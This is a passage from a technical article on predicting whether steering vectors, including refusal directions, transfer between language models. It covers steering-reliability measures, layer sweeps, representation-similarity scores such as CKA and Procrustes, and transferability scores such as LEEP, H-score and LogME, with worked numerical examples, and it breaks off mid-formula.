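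*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), by Tan, Chanin and colleagues, reported that a steering vector carries over better to new prompts when the unsteered model behaves similarly on the old and new ones. Vectors therefore tend to carry over less well when the aim is to push a model towards something it does not normally do, which is a problem for safety work because teams often steer models for that purpose.

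### Agreement among the training pairs

Tan and colleagues were also the first to measure how much the effect of one vector varies from example to example. They found that it varied a lot, and that how well a vector generalised was mostly a property of the dataset. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the reason in the activations. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a large one later. For each behaviour, they took 250 questions, appended first the matching answer and then the other one, and recorded the activations at layer 13 of 32. The steering vector $s$ is the average of the differences:

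$$\Delta_i = a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-), \qquad s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i.$$

They added $s$ to the activations on 500 other questions and measured the change in $m(x)$. On average the vectors moved the model toward the intended answer, but on about a third of the questions the model moved away from it. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

The training activations gave advance notice of which behaviours would go badly. The relevant measure is how closely the individual differences point along their own average:

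$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i \cdot s}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|s\|}.$$

Behaviours with a higher $C$ had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite effect. If the pairs give different directions, the average direction fits few of them well.

The four activations used earlier to introduce the refusal direction show how to compute $C$. Pairing (4, 1) with (2, 5) and (6, 3) with (2, 7) gives the differences (2, −4) and (4, −4), which average to (3, −4). Their cosines with that average are 0.984 and 0.990, so $C$ is 0.99. Swapping the two harmless prompts changes the differences to (2, −6) and (4, −2). The average, and therefore the steering vector, stays the same, but $C$ falls to 0.92. Because $C$ depends on how the prompts are paired, the check suits data with natural pairs, such as one question with two answers. Separate lists of harmful and harmless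 prompts have no natural pairing, so a team that wants to use $C$ for refusal should write matched prompts.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis (Braun, 2025), extends the analysis on the same model and questions. Braun divided the average length of the differences by the length of $s$. This ratio is at least 1 and grows when the differences cancel each other out. It was near 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. The projections of the differences onto $s$ average exactly $\|s\|$, so when the differences have similar lengths, as they did here, $C$ is roughly the inverse of the ratio. $C$ was therefore about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least steerable. These values come from one layer of one model and would make poor cutoffs elsewhere.

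The prompt format also affects $C$. Braun built vectors from seven formats, some of which put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question. For two of the formats with instructions and no appended answer, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs were enough to fix the direction for most behaviours, compared with about 150 for the original format. Yet no format steered clearly better than the others. The repeated instruction probably shifts every activation in the same way, which raises the agreement without making the behaviour easier to steer. A team that compares $C$ between its old and new models therefore has to use identical prompts in both.

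### Separation along the direction

The other measurement on recorded activations asks whether examples with and without the behaviour lie apart along the steering vector. The team projects every activation onto $s$ and computes the *discriminability index*,

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean projections of the two classes and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. In the toy example, the harmful prompts score 1.6 and 1.2 and the harmless ones −2.8 and −4.4. The means are 5 apart, the variances are 0.04 and 0.64, and $d'$ is about 8.6. Real classes overlap more. For bell-shaped classes of equal spread, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a $d'$ of 2 to 0.92.

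Unlike $C$, $d'$ needs no pairs, so it works with plain lists of harmful and harmless prompts. Across the 36 behaviours, Braun and colleagues found that higher $d'$ and higher $C$ were both associated with larger effects and fewer reversals. The two measures were correlated, so a team that computes both should not count them as independent evidence.

The team should project onto the steering vector itself, using prompts that played no part in building it. When Braun instead trained a classifier to find the best separating direction, it fully separated the examples even for a poorly steerable behaviour. A linear classifier can separate almost any training data when there are more dimensions than examples. The probes of Nguyen and colleagues all had an AUC of 1.00 on their training data, but on one exam dataset their AUC was only 0.61 to 0.70 on new examples.

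### The depth sweep

A good direction can still fail at the wrong layer. In a depth sweep, the team builds the native direction at several relative depths $d$, adds it at several strengths $\alpha$, and takes the largest effect that leaves the text coherent:

$$E^{*} = \max_{d,\,\alpha}\; E(d, \alpha) - E_0.$$

Armstrong and colleagues did this for refusal at three depths and five strengths. The table gives the highest refusal rate they reached on harmless prompts at each depth, next to each model's refusal rate on harmful prompts without steering.

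| Model | Unsteered, harmful prompts | Depth 0.25 | Depth 0.5 | Depth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73% | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 94% | 58% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 9% | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 56% | 100% | 98% |
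| Gemma-2-27B | 89% | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 38% | 88% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The middle of the model is the best depth to try first, but no single depth works in every model. In Qwen2.5-72B, steering works only at three quarters of the way up, which is the only depth where it fails in Llama-3.1-8B. Models from the same family can differ too. Steering at half depth works in Qwen2.5-7B but not in Qwen2.5-72B.

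This check takes the most compute because it needs generated answers. Testing three depths and five strengths on 64 prompts requires 960 answers. A smaller sweep will still catch a large effect. If a setting makes the model refuse half of all harmless prompts, the chance of seeing no refusals in 16 tries is about 1 in 65,000. If the setting adds only ten percentage points to a rate near zero, the chance of seeing none is 19%, so a small sweep cannot rule out a weak effect. The team should also retest the best setting on fresh prompts, since choosing the best of fifteen noisy results will overstate its effect.

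The sweep is worth running because the layer where a behaviour is easiest to read may not be the best layer for steering it. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Nadaf found that the best layer for steering towards the capital of a country was on average between the sixth and the seventh. Nadaf also tried to read the answers with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. Across the six models, answers that were readable at all this way became readable only from about layer 22 onwards. Nguyen and colleagues chose their steering layer by probe accuracy, which they note is a weak criterion. A layer they did not try might have worked better in the two models where their steering mostly failed.

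### How well the checks predict steering

Nadaf ran the largest test, though on word tasks. It covered 12 tasks and six models, the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Nadaf wrote eight prompt templates for each task, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =", built a vector from each template, and applied it to the other seven. This gave 56 ordered pairs of templates per task in each model, or 4,032 in total.

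Unsteered accuracy correlated with steering success at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. Part of this correlation is automatic, because success here means accuracy after steering, which includes whatever the model could already do. A vector with no effect would have produced a correlation of exactly 1. The result therefore supports the baseline check less strongly than it appears to. A fairer test would correlate the baseline with the gain from steering. The hint experiments of Nguyen and colleagues come closer to that. On one exam dataset, their three models mentioned the hints at nearly the same rate before steering (52%, 47% and 47%). Steering changed these rates to 51%, 48% and 54%, so the baseline did not indicate which model would respond.

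More surprisingly, Nadaf found that the cosine similarity between two templates' own vectors barely helps predict how well a vector from one template works on the other, once the task is known. The task alone explained 40% to 58% of the variance in accuracy across pairs, and adding cosine similarity raised that by at most 1.1 percentage points.

An earlier study by Nadaf, with three tasks and one model, had even found a *negative* correlation of −0.572 between cosine and success. It was a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across pooled data differs from the trend inside every group. Invented numbers show how this happens:

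| Task | Cosine between templates | Accuracy after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 80%, 82%, 84% |
| Hard | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 10%, 12%, 14% |

Within each task, a higher cosine goes with higher accuracy. Across all six points, the correlation is −0.74, because the hard task happens to have the more similar templates. In the earlier study, two of the three tasks barely worked, and their positions largely determined the pooled trend. With 12 tasks, the pooled correlation shrank to between −0.20 and 0.13. The signs still differed in the chat version of Mistral, where the pooled correlation was negative but the average within a task was 0.14.

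This does not contradict Braun and colleagues, because the two cosines measure different things. Nadaf compared finished vectors from different templates, whereas $C$ compares the training pairs used to build a single vector. The two papers agree about finished vectors, since Braun and colleagues also found that vectors for one behaviour could have a cosine as low as 0.07 and still steer about equally well. $C$ might partly explain why task identity is so informative in Nadaf's data. But the paradox is a reason for caution about $C$ too, because the evidence for $C$ is a trend across 36 behaviours in one model. The team needs to compare one behaviour across models, and the trend need not hold there.

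The separation check has a mixed record as well. Sadeghi and Becker compared detecting and steering directly in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes, which records how widely examples of the same class spread in each direction. A small $\lambda$ gives a probe that avoids the noisy directions, and a very large one gives back the difference of means. Suppose $\Delta\mu = (3, 3)$, and the spread within classes has variance 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. With $\lambda = 0$, the direction is (0.33, 3), which almost ignores the noisy first coordinate. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction turns back towards equal weights.

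In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best probe was not the best steering direction. In the main experiments, the best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, while the difference of means had only 0.60 to 0.89. Yet for truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means when both had the same side effect on neutral text. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. Some directions between them steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but most of that gain disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text to build the directions and to steer. So a team can't infer much about steering from finding an excellent probe in its new model, and a mediocre AUC for the difference of means doesn't mean that steering will fail.

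Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between probe accuracy and steering effect across their four kinds of hint, but with four points per model and AUCs between 0.61 and 0.70, they could have detected only a very strong one. Nadaf provides stronger evidence. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer. In only 3 did the logit lens find the answer while steering failed. A small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10, but nothing Nadaf tried recovered it in the other 5. Failing to read a behaviour from the activations is therefore only weak evidence that steering will fail.

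None of these studies tested whether $C$ or $d'$ predicts which models can be steered on a given behaviour by comparing many models. A team that has already steered several models can run this test on its own records, using the same prompts for every model and calculating a separate correlation for each behaviour. Until then, a small depth sweep deserves more weight than either number because it tests the intervention directly.

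## Comparing the two models' representations as a whole

Even if the target model can be steered, a direction carried over from another model will only work if the two models represent prompts in compatible ways. The quickest check is to run the same prompts through both models, record the activations at one layer of each, and compute a single score for how similar the two sets are. This takes minutes and doesn't require labels or a map between the models. But researchers mostly developed these scores to study how networks learn, so whether they predict transfer is a separate question.

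### Four measures of similarity

Let $X$ hold the source's activations, one row per prompt, and $Y$ the target's activations on the same prompts, each with its average row subtracted. The most common score is linear *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when prompts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. The models can have different widths, and rotating either one leaves the score unchanged.

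Here is an invented example with four prompts and two possible targets.

| Prompt | Source | Turned target | Mismatched target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, harmful | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Chemistry, harmless | (3, −1) | (1, 3) | (3, −1) |
| Computing, harmful | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) | (−3, −1) |
| Computing, harmless | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) | (−3, 1) |

The source's first coordinate records the topic and its second records harm. The turned target is the source rotated by 90 degrees. The mismatched target records the topic in the same way as the source, but its second coordinate doesn't track harm. Its harmful and harmless prompts both average (0, 0), so their difference of means is zero and there is no refusal direction to find.

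For the source and the mismatched target, $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ both have 36 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while $Y^{\top}X$ has 36 and 0. So

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{36^2}{36^2 + 4^2} = \frac{1296}{1312} \approx 0.988.$$

The turned target scores exactly 1. CKA is right to ignore the rotation, but it hardly drops when the harm signal disappears.

*Procrustes distance* measures what remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. With each set scaled so that its squared entries sum to 1,

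$$d = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I}\|Y - XQ\|_F^2 = 2 - 2\|X^{\top}Y\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values, which say how much a matrix stretches space along each of its main axes. The distance runs from 0 to 2. It is 0 for the turned target and 2 − 2(36/40) = 0.2 for the mismatched one. Procrustes distance allows only rotations, so two models can look different merely because one stretches some directions more, which a linear map could undo.

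*Neighbour overlap* discards distances altogether. For each prompt $i$, let $A_i$ be the $k$ prompts with the closest activations in the source, and $B_i$ the $k$ closest in the target. With $n$ prompts, the score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

$$S = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i} |A_i \cap B_i|.$$

With $k = 1$, every prompt's nearest neighbour in the example is the other prompt on its topic, so the overlap is a perfect 1 even for the mismatched target.

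*Model stitching* tests use instead of shape. Researchers feed the early layers of one network into the later layers of another, usually through a small fitted map, and measure how well the hybrid performs. As Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, recount, Bansal and colleagues did this in 2021 with little loss of performance. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that a CKA value has no intuitive meaning by itself, and found in image classifiers that CKA and stitching can disagree considerably. But a stitched model's average performance depends on the test text. If that text contains few harmful requests, a hybrid that has lost the harm signal can still do well. (Researchers also use stitching maps to move features and steering vectors, as in *Transferring Linear Features Across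 Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025).)

### How a safety direction gets lost in the average

In the example, harm accounts for 4 of the 40 units of variance, or 10%. Losing it moves Procrustes distance by 10% of its range but lowers CKA by only 1.2%. If harm accounted for 1% of the variance, CKA would still be 0.9999 after losing it. CKA changes so little because it squares the singular values, so the directions along which activations vary most dominate the score, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains.

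The choice of prompts can shrink the harm signal further. If a share $q$ of the prompts is harmful and $r$ is the difference between the harmful and harmless means, the split between the two groups contributes $q(1-q)\|r\|^2$ to the variance. That is $0.25\|r\|^2$ when half the prompts are harmful and about $0.01\|r\|^2$ when 1% are. Ordinary text therefore gives a refusal direction roughly 25 times less variance than a balanced set of prompts, and CKA squares that smaller share. A team that still computes CKA should use balanced prompts, although differences in topic may still dominate the result.

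Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed the problem in BERT, an early language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer one by one, starting with those of least variance, and measured how far the result was from the original. Their baseline was the distance between copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. CKA distance exceeded its baseline only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance exceeded its baseline after they had deleted about 85% of the components, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

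They then tested the measures more generally. From a collection of networks, they took the best performer on a task as a reference and checked whether networks with less similar representations to it also differed more from it in performance. The table gives some of the rank correlations for language models.

| What differed between the networks | Performance measure | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
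| Pretraining run and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Pretraining run and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on sentence pairs built to defeat a shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on an antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on a numerical stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 |

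The last two rows are closest to a team's situation because they compare separately trained models on behaviour outside the usual test data. Neither measure is much use in those rows. The correlations are high only where the differences are crude, such as a different layer or missing components. Researchers can also manufacture high scores. A 2023 survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, describes work in which researchers set the CKA between layers to values chosen in advance while hardly changing the models' behaviour.

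### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the optimism about similarity scores comes from the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between image and text models, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If this were fully true, a team could expect its interventions to carry over more easily with each generation of larger models.

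Part of the evidence was an artifact of the measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that unrelated activations can have a CKA well above 0, and that this baseline rises with the width of the models relative to the number of prompts. For pure noise with $d$ dimensions and $n$ prompts, the baseline is roughly $d/(n+d)$, so 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 prompts would give 0.8. Depth also inflates the score, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

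Their correction shuffles the order of the prompts in one model, recomputes the score many times, and takes a high value $\tau$ of the shuffled scores, usually the 95th percentile, as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.84 becomes 0.77 if $\tau$ is 0.3, but only 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.8. A team that searches for the best pair of layers has to repeat the search after every shuffle.

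Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models come to agree on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the shortest network of links joining all the samples. The agreement weakened as the comparison required distances to match more closely.

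Both papers compared text with images or video, so they are only indirect evidence about pairs of language models. The distinction still matters for steering, because each input could have the same nearest neighbours in two models even if one model's representation space is a curved distortion of the other's. In that case, no single vector in the target model would correspond to the source model's direction at every point.

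### Similar representations, different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They tested 14 chat models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The models' representations were more similar on problems that most of the models failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. Pairs of models also had a higher CKA when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906).

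They also looked in the activations for a signal that a model was about to answer correctly. A probe trained to detect this signal in one model was right 66% of the time when tested on another. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the shared signal was weak. Removing it changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the set of problems. Information that two models share may therefore have little influence on what either of them does.

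Usama and Chang's most quoted result is probably less secure. They found that CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before correctness becomes readable and 0.274 in the layers after, and they infer that findings about late layers are unlikely to transfer. But elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, and Armstrong and colleagues measured 0.85 at 90% depth. Armstrong and colleagues also successfully transferred refusal directions into Qwen2.5-72B at 75% depth. A low CKA in late layers is therefore not enough reason to give up on a transfer.

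Usama and Chang's comparison with untrained models is more useful for practice. Networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. They attribute this to the shared transformer design. Shuffling the prompts shows whether two models are related at all, but a team also needs the untrained baseline to find out whether training contributed to the similarity.

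### Whether similarity forecasts transfer

Armstrong and colleagues measured CKA for 136 pairs of chat models, a larger set than the 110 pairs in their transfer experiments. CKA at mid-depth averaged 0.84, compared with 0.01 for shuffled prompts. Yet the average recovery for refusal was 2% when they fitted the map on mathematics problems, 54% when they used ordinary questions, and 102% when they added some harmful and harmless instructions to the ordinary questions. CKA doesn't involve a map, so a pair of models has the same CKA in all three cases, and a team can't use it to predict which of these results to expect.

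CKA might still help to rank pairs by recovery when the map stays the same, but the evidence is indirect. With the map fitted on ordinary questions, average recovery ranged from 12% with Qwen2.5-7B as the target to 81% with Gemma-2-2B. Pairs from the same family had slightly higher CKA than pairs from different families (0.87 and 0.82) and slightly higher recovery (58% and 53%), but the error intervals for recovery overlap widely. When harmful and harmless instructions were added to the map's data, recovery was 102% for both groups. Armstrong and colleagues also compared all the distances between prompts in the two models, and found that pairs with better agreement had more accurate maps (rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.67). However, an accurate map of ordinary prompts does not guarantee that the intervention will work, as the 54% shows.

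A newcomer to the field, working alone, measured similarity and transfer in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 10,000 passages of general text and a version of CKA that corrects for the upward bias. Two Llama models had a CKA similarity of 0.91 at their best-matching layers, while four pairs from different families scored 0.18 to 0.22. The researcher also used a linear map to transfer a topic probe from one Llama model to the other. The transferred probe was 97% accurate, close to the 98.6% of a probe trained on that model. A topic probe transferred from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B was 71% accurate, and a sentiment probe did no better than chance.

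CKA and transfer agree here, but the probe test had only two pairs, and knowing which models belonged to the same family would have given the same forecast. A team that took 0.22 as a reason to stop would have been wrong about refusal. Armstrong and colleagues carried refusal directions between the chat versions of the same two models, and when the data used to fit the map included a full set of harmful and harmless instructions, none of their 500 runs recovered less than 67%. The gap between 0.22 and 0.82 for models from different families shows how much CKA depends on the prompts, the models and the formula, so a cutoff from one study should not be used in another.

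Successful transfers alone can't show whether similarity predicts transfer either. Lee and colleagues compared the vectors that models store for each token. These token vectors had similar relative positions across most Llama 3 models and across GPT-2 models, and steering vectors moved between models in the same family mostly behaved like the receiving model's own. The Gemma 2 models were much less alike, but Lee and colleagues did not try moving steering vectors between them, so there is no low-similarity case for comparison.

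CKA has predicted poorly in related uses. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) examined how well models apply a task learned in one language to another, across African languages. CKA significantly predicted this transfer in only 2 of 9 conditions. Pooling results from different models also reversed the sign of correlations between embedding similarity and transfer, the same paradox that Nadaf found with steering vectors.

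CKA may not even be a good way to choose layers. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues fitted maps between 42 ordered pairs of models in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026). For models of similar size, matching layers by CKA gave a retrieval score of 0.54, compared with 0.73 for matching them by relative depth. However, their CKA version blended many source layers into each target layer, which may account for some of the difference.

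### Overlap in the subspace that matters

Instead of comparing everything the models represent, a team could compare only the part the intervention acts on. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, did this for models that control robots. They recorded activations during successful and failed attempts at each task and turned each set into a filter,

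$$C = R(R + \alpha^{-2}I)^{-1},$$

where $R$ is the covariance of the activations and $\alpha$ is a setting. The filter keeps directions along which the activations vary a lot and suppresses the others. To steer, they combined the two filters so as to keep directions that were prominent in successes but not in failures.

They then applied the steering built for one task to a different task and compared the gain in success rate with the overlap between the tasks' filters:

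$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{source}}\,C_{\text{target}})}{\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{source}}^2)}.$$

If the source task's filter keeps two directions and the target task's filter keeps only one of them, the overlap is 0.5. Overlap between the *failure* filters correlated with the gain at $r$ = 0.30 on one set of tasks and 0.49 on another. Overlap between the *success* filters did not predict the gain (absolute correlations below 0.13). Miao and colleagues' explanation is that the steering works by suppressing failure directions, so it helps a new task that fails in a similar way.

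These correlations account for only 9% and 24% of the variation in gains. The pairs also share tasks, so they are not independent and provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. More importantly, the steering moved between tasks inside one model, where both filters use the same coordinates. To compute the same overlap for two different models, a team would first need a map between the models' coordinates.

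## Adapting transferability scores from transfer learning

CKA and similar scores don't use information about which prompts are harmful, so they can miss the loss of a refusal direction. Some scores from *transfer learning*, the reuse of a model trained on one task for a different task, also take little compute but do use labels. These scores are computed from one model at a time, so they don't need a map.

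Suppose a hospital has a few thousand labelled scans and dozens of pretrained image models to choose from. Fine-tuning every candidate would take too long. A *transferability score* estimates how well each model would classify the scans after fine-tuning, using a single pass over them and no further training. Researchers have proposed many such scores, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, find little consensus on which is most reliable. A safety team could try the same scores on a new language model, with harmful and harmless prompts in place of the scans.

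### LEEP, step by step

*LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) starts from a classifier that already sorts inputs into other classes. In an invented example, the classifier sorts text into "weapons" and "cooking", and the new task is to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Prompt | "Weapons" | "Cooking" | True label | Probability LEEP gives the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
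| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | harmful | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | harmful | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | harmless | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | harmless | 0.68 |

The classifier's probabilities $\theta(x_i)_z$ for its old classes $z$ fill the second and third columns. The next step measures how often each old class goes with each new label $y$:

$$\hat{P}(y \mid z) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = y}\theta(x_i)_z}{\sum_{i}\theta(x_i)_z}.$$

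The "weapons" column adds up to 2.0, and the harmful prompts account for 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 of that, so $\hat{P}(\text{harmful} \mid \text{weapons})$ is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.2 for "harmful" given "cooking". These numbers turn the old classifier into a predictor of the new labels. For prompt 1, the probability of "harmful" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. LEEP is the average logarithm of the probability given to the true label:

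$$\mathrm{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\sum_{z}\hat{P}(y_i \mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\Big).$$

Here it is −0.39. A classifier that gave every prompt 0.5 and 0.5 would score −0.69, and a perfect one would score 0.

LEEP takes a single pass through the data. If researchers freeze the model and train a new final layer on the same data, the best such layer's average log-likelihood is guaranteed to be at least as high as the LEEP score, as long as the allowed layers include LEEP's own predictor. But LEEP estimates its table and tests it on the same examples, so it can overfit.

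A chat model has no short list of old classes. A team could use the model's next-token probabilities, but with 100,000 tokens and a few hundred prompts, most entries in the table would depend on one or two prompts. The N-LEEP variant avoids this by compressing the activations, sorting them into clusters with a mixture of Gaussians, and using the clusters as the old classes.

### The H-score and the Fisher discriminant

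The H-score works directly on activations. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, define it as

$$H = \mathrm{tr}\big(\mathrm{cov}(f)^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(\mathbb{E}[f \mid Y])\big),$$

where $f$ is the activation vector and $Y$ the label. The second covariance measures how far apart the class averages lie, and the first corrects for how much the activations vary overall. The derivation assumes that labels depend only weakly on activations. With $m$ examples and $k$ dimensions, the computation takes time proportional to $mk^2$.

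With two classes, the H-score is a rescaled version of a much older quantity. Let a share $p$ of the prompts be harmful, let $r$ be the difference of means, and let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance within the classes. The covariance of the class averages is $p(1-p)\,rr^{\top}$, and the total covariance is $\Sigma_W + p(1-p)\,rr^{\top}$. Inverting that sum gives

$$H = \frac{p(1-p)J}{1 + p(1-p)J}, \qquad J = r^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}r = \max_w \frac{(w^{\top}r)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma_W w}.$$

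The ratio on the right is Fisher's discriminant criterion, the squared gap between the class means along a direction $w$ divided by the variance within the classes along $w$. The best $w$ is $\Sigma_W^{-1}r$, the probe in Sadeghi and Becker's family at $\lambda = 0$. So if the share of harmful prompts is fixed, the H-score ranks models by how well the best linear probe separates the classes. For balanced classes, $J$ is the square of $d'$ along that probe, and $H = d'^2/(4 + d'^2)$.

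A steering vector is usually the difference of means, which can separate the classes much less well than the best linear direction. In the earlier example, with $r = (3, 3)$ and variances of 9 and 1, $J$ is 10 and $H$ is 0.71. Along $r$ itself, Fisher's ratio is only 3.6, which gives an $H$ of 0.47. A team that wants to steer should compute the H-score on the projection onto $r$, but that one-dimensional score contains the same information as $d'$.

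The full H-score also needs far more prompts than a safety team is likely to have. For two classes, it equals the share of variance in a 0-or-1 label that linear regression on the activations explains. With 256 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, regression can usually fit any labels perfectly, so even random labels would score 1. (The covariance has no ordinary inverse here, so this assumes the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse.) Lowering the score for random labels to about 0.1 would take roughly 41,000 prompts. *Newer is not always better* (Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2021) attributes the H-score's poor results to such problems in estimating the covariance. It proposes *shrinkage*, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix. If that matrix is a multiple of the identity, shrinkage also moves the direction implied by the score away from the best probe's and back towards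 the difference of means.

### LogME and PACTran

LogME avoids relying on one best-fitting probe. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, ask how probable the labels are when averaged over all linear predictors $w$:

$$p(y \mid F) = \int p(w)\,p(y \mid F, w)\,dw.$$

Each row of $F$ holds the activations for one prompt. The method assumes that the weights in $w$ follow a Gaussian with variance $1/\alpha$, and that the labels equal $Fw$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $1/\beta$. The integral then has an exact solution. With $D$ dimensions, $A = \alpha I + \beta F^{\top}F$ and $m = \beta A^{-1}F^{\top}y$, its logarithm is

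$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{n}{2}\log\tfrac{\beta}{2\pi} + \tfrac{D}{2}\log\alpha - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|Fm - y\|^2 - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|m\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|A|.$$

An iterative procedure finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that maximise $\mathcal{L}$, usually in three rounds or fewer, and LogME is the maximum value of $\mathcal{L}$ divided by $n$.

Suppose $\alpha = \beta = 1$, and two harmful prompts have the label 1 and two harmless ones have the label −1. A single activation with the values 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 tracks the labels and scores −1.31 per prompt. The values 1.5, −1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 have the same spread but don't track the labels, and they score −1.64. Neither score means much alone. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) criticizes LogME for this, noting that a value of 1 is neither good nor bad until one compares it with other models' scores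 on the same task.

Both LogME and the H-score treat labels as numbers to fit by least squares, which is an odd choice for classification. *PACTran* uses the usual classification loss and adds a penalty from learning theory. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *PACTran*, start from a bound on the loss that a trained final layer will have on new data. In the Gaussian version, the score is

$$\hat{L}(\theta_*) + \frac{\|\theta_*\|^2}{2\beta} + \frac{KD\sigma_0^2}{2\beta}\log\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_*^2},$$

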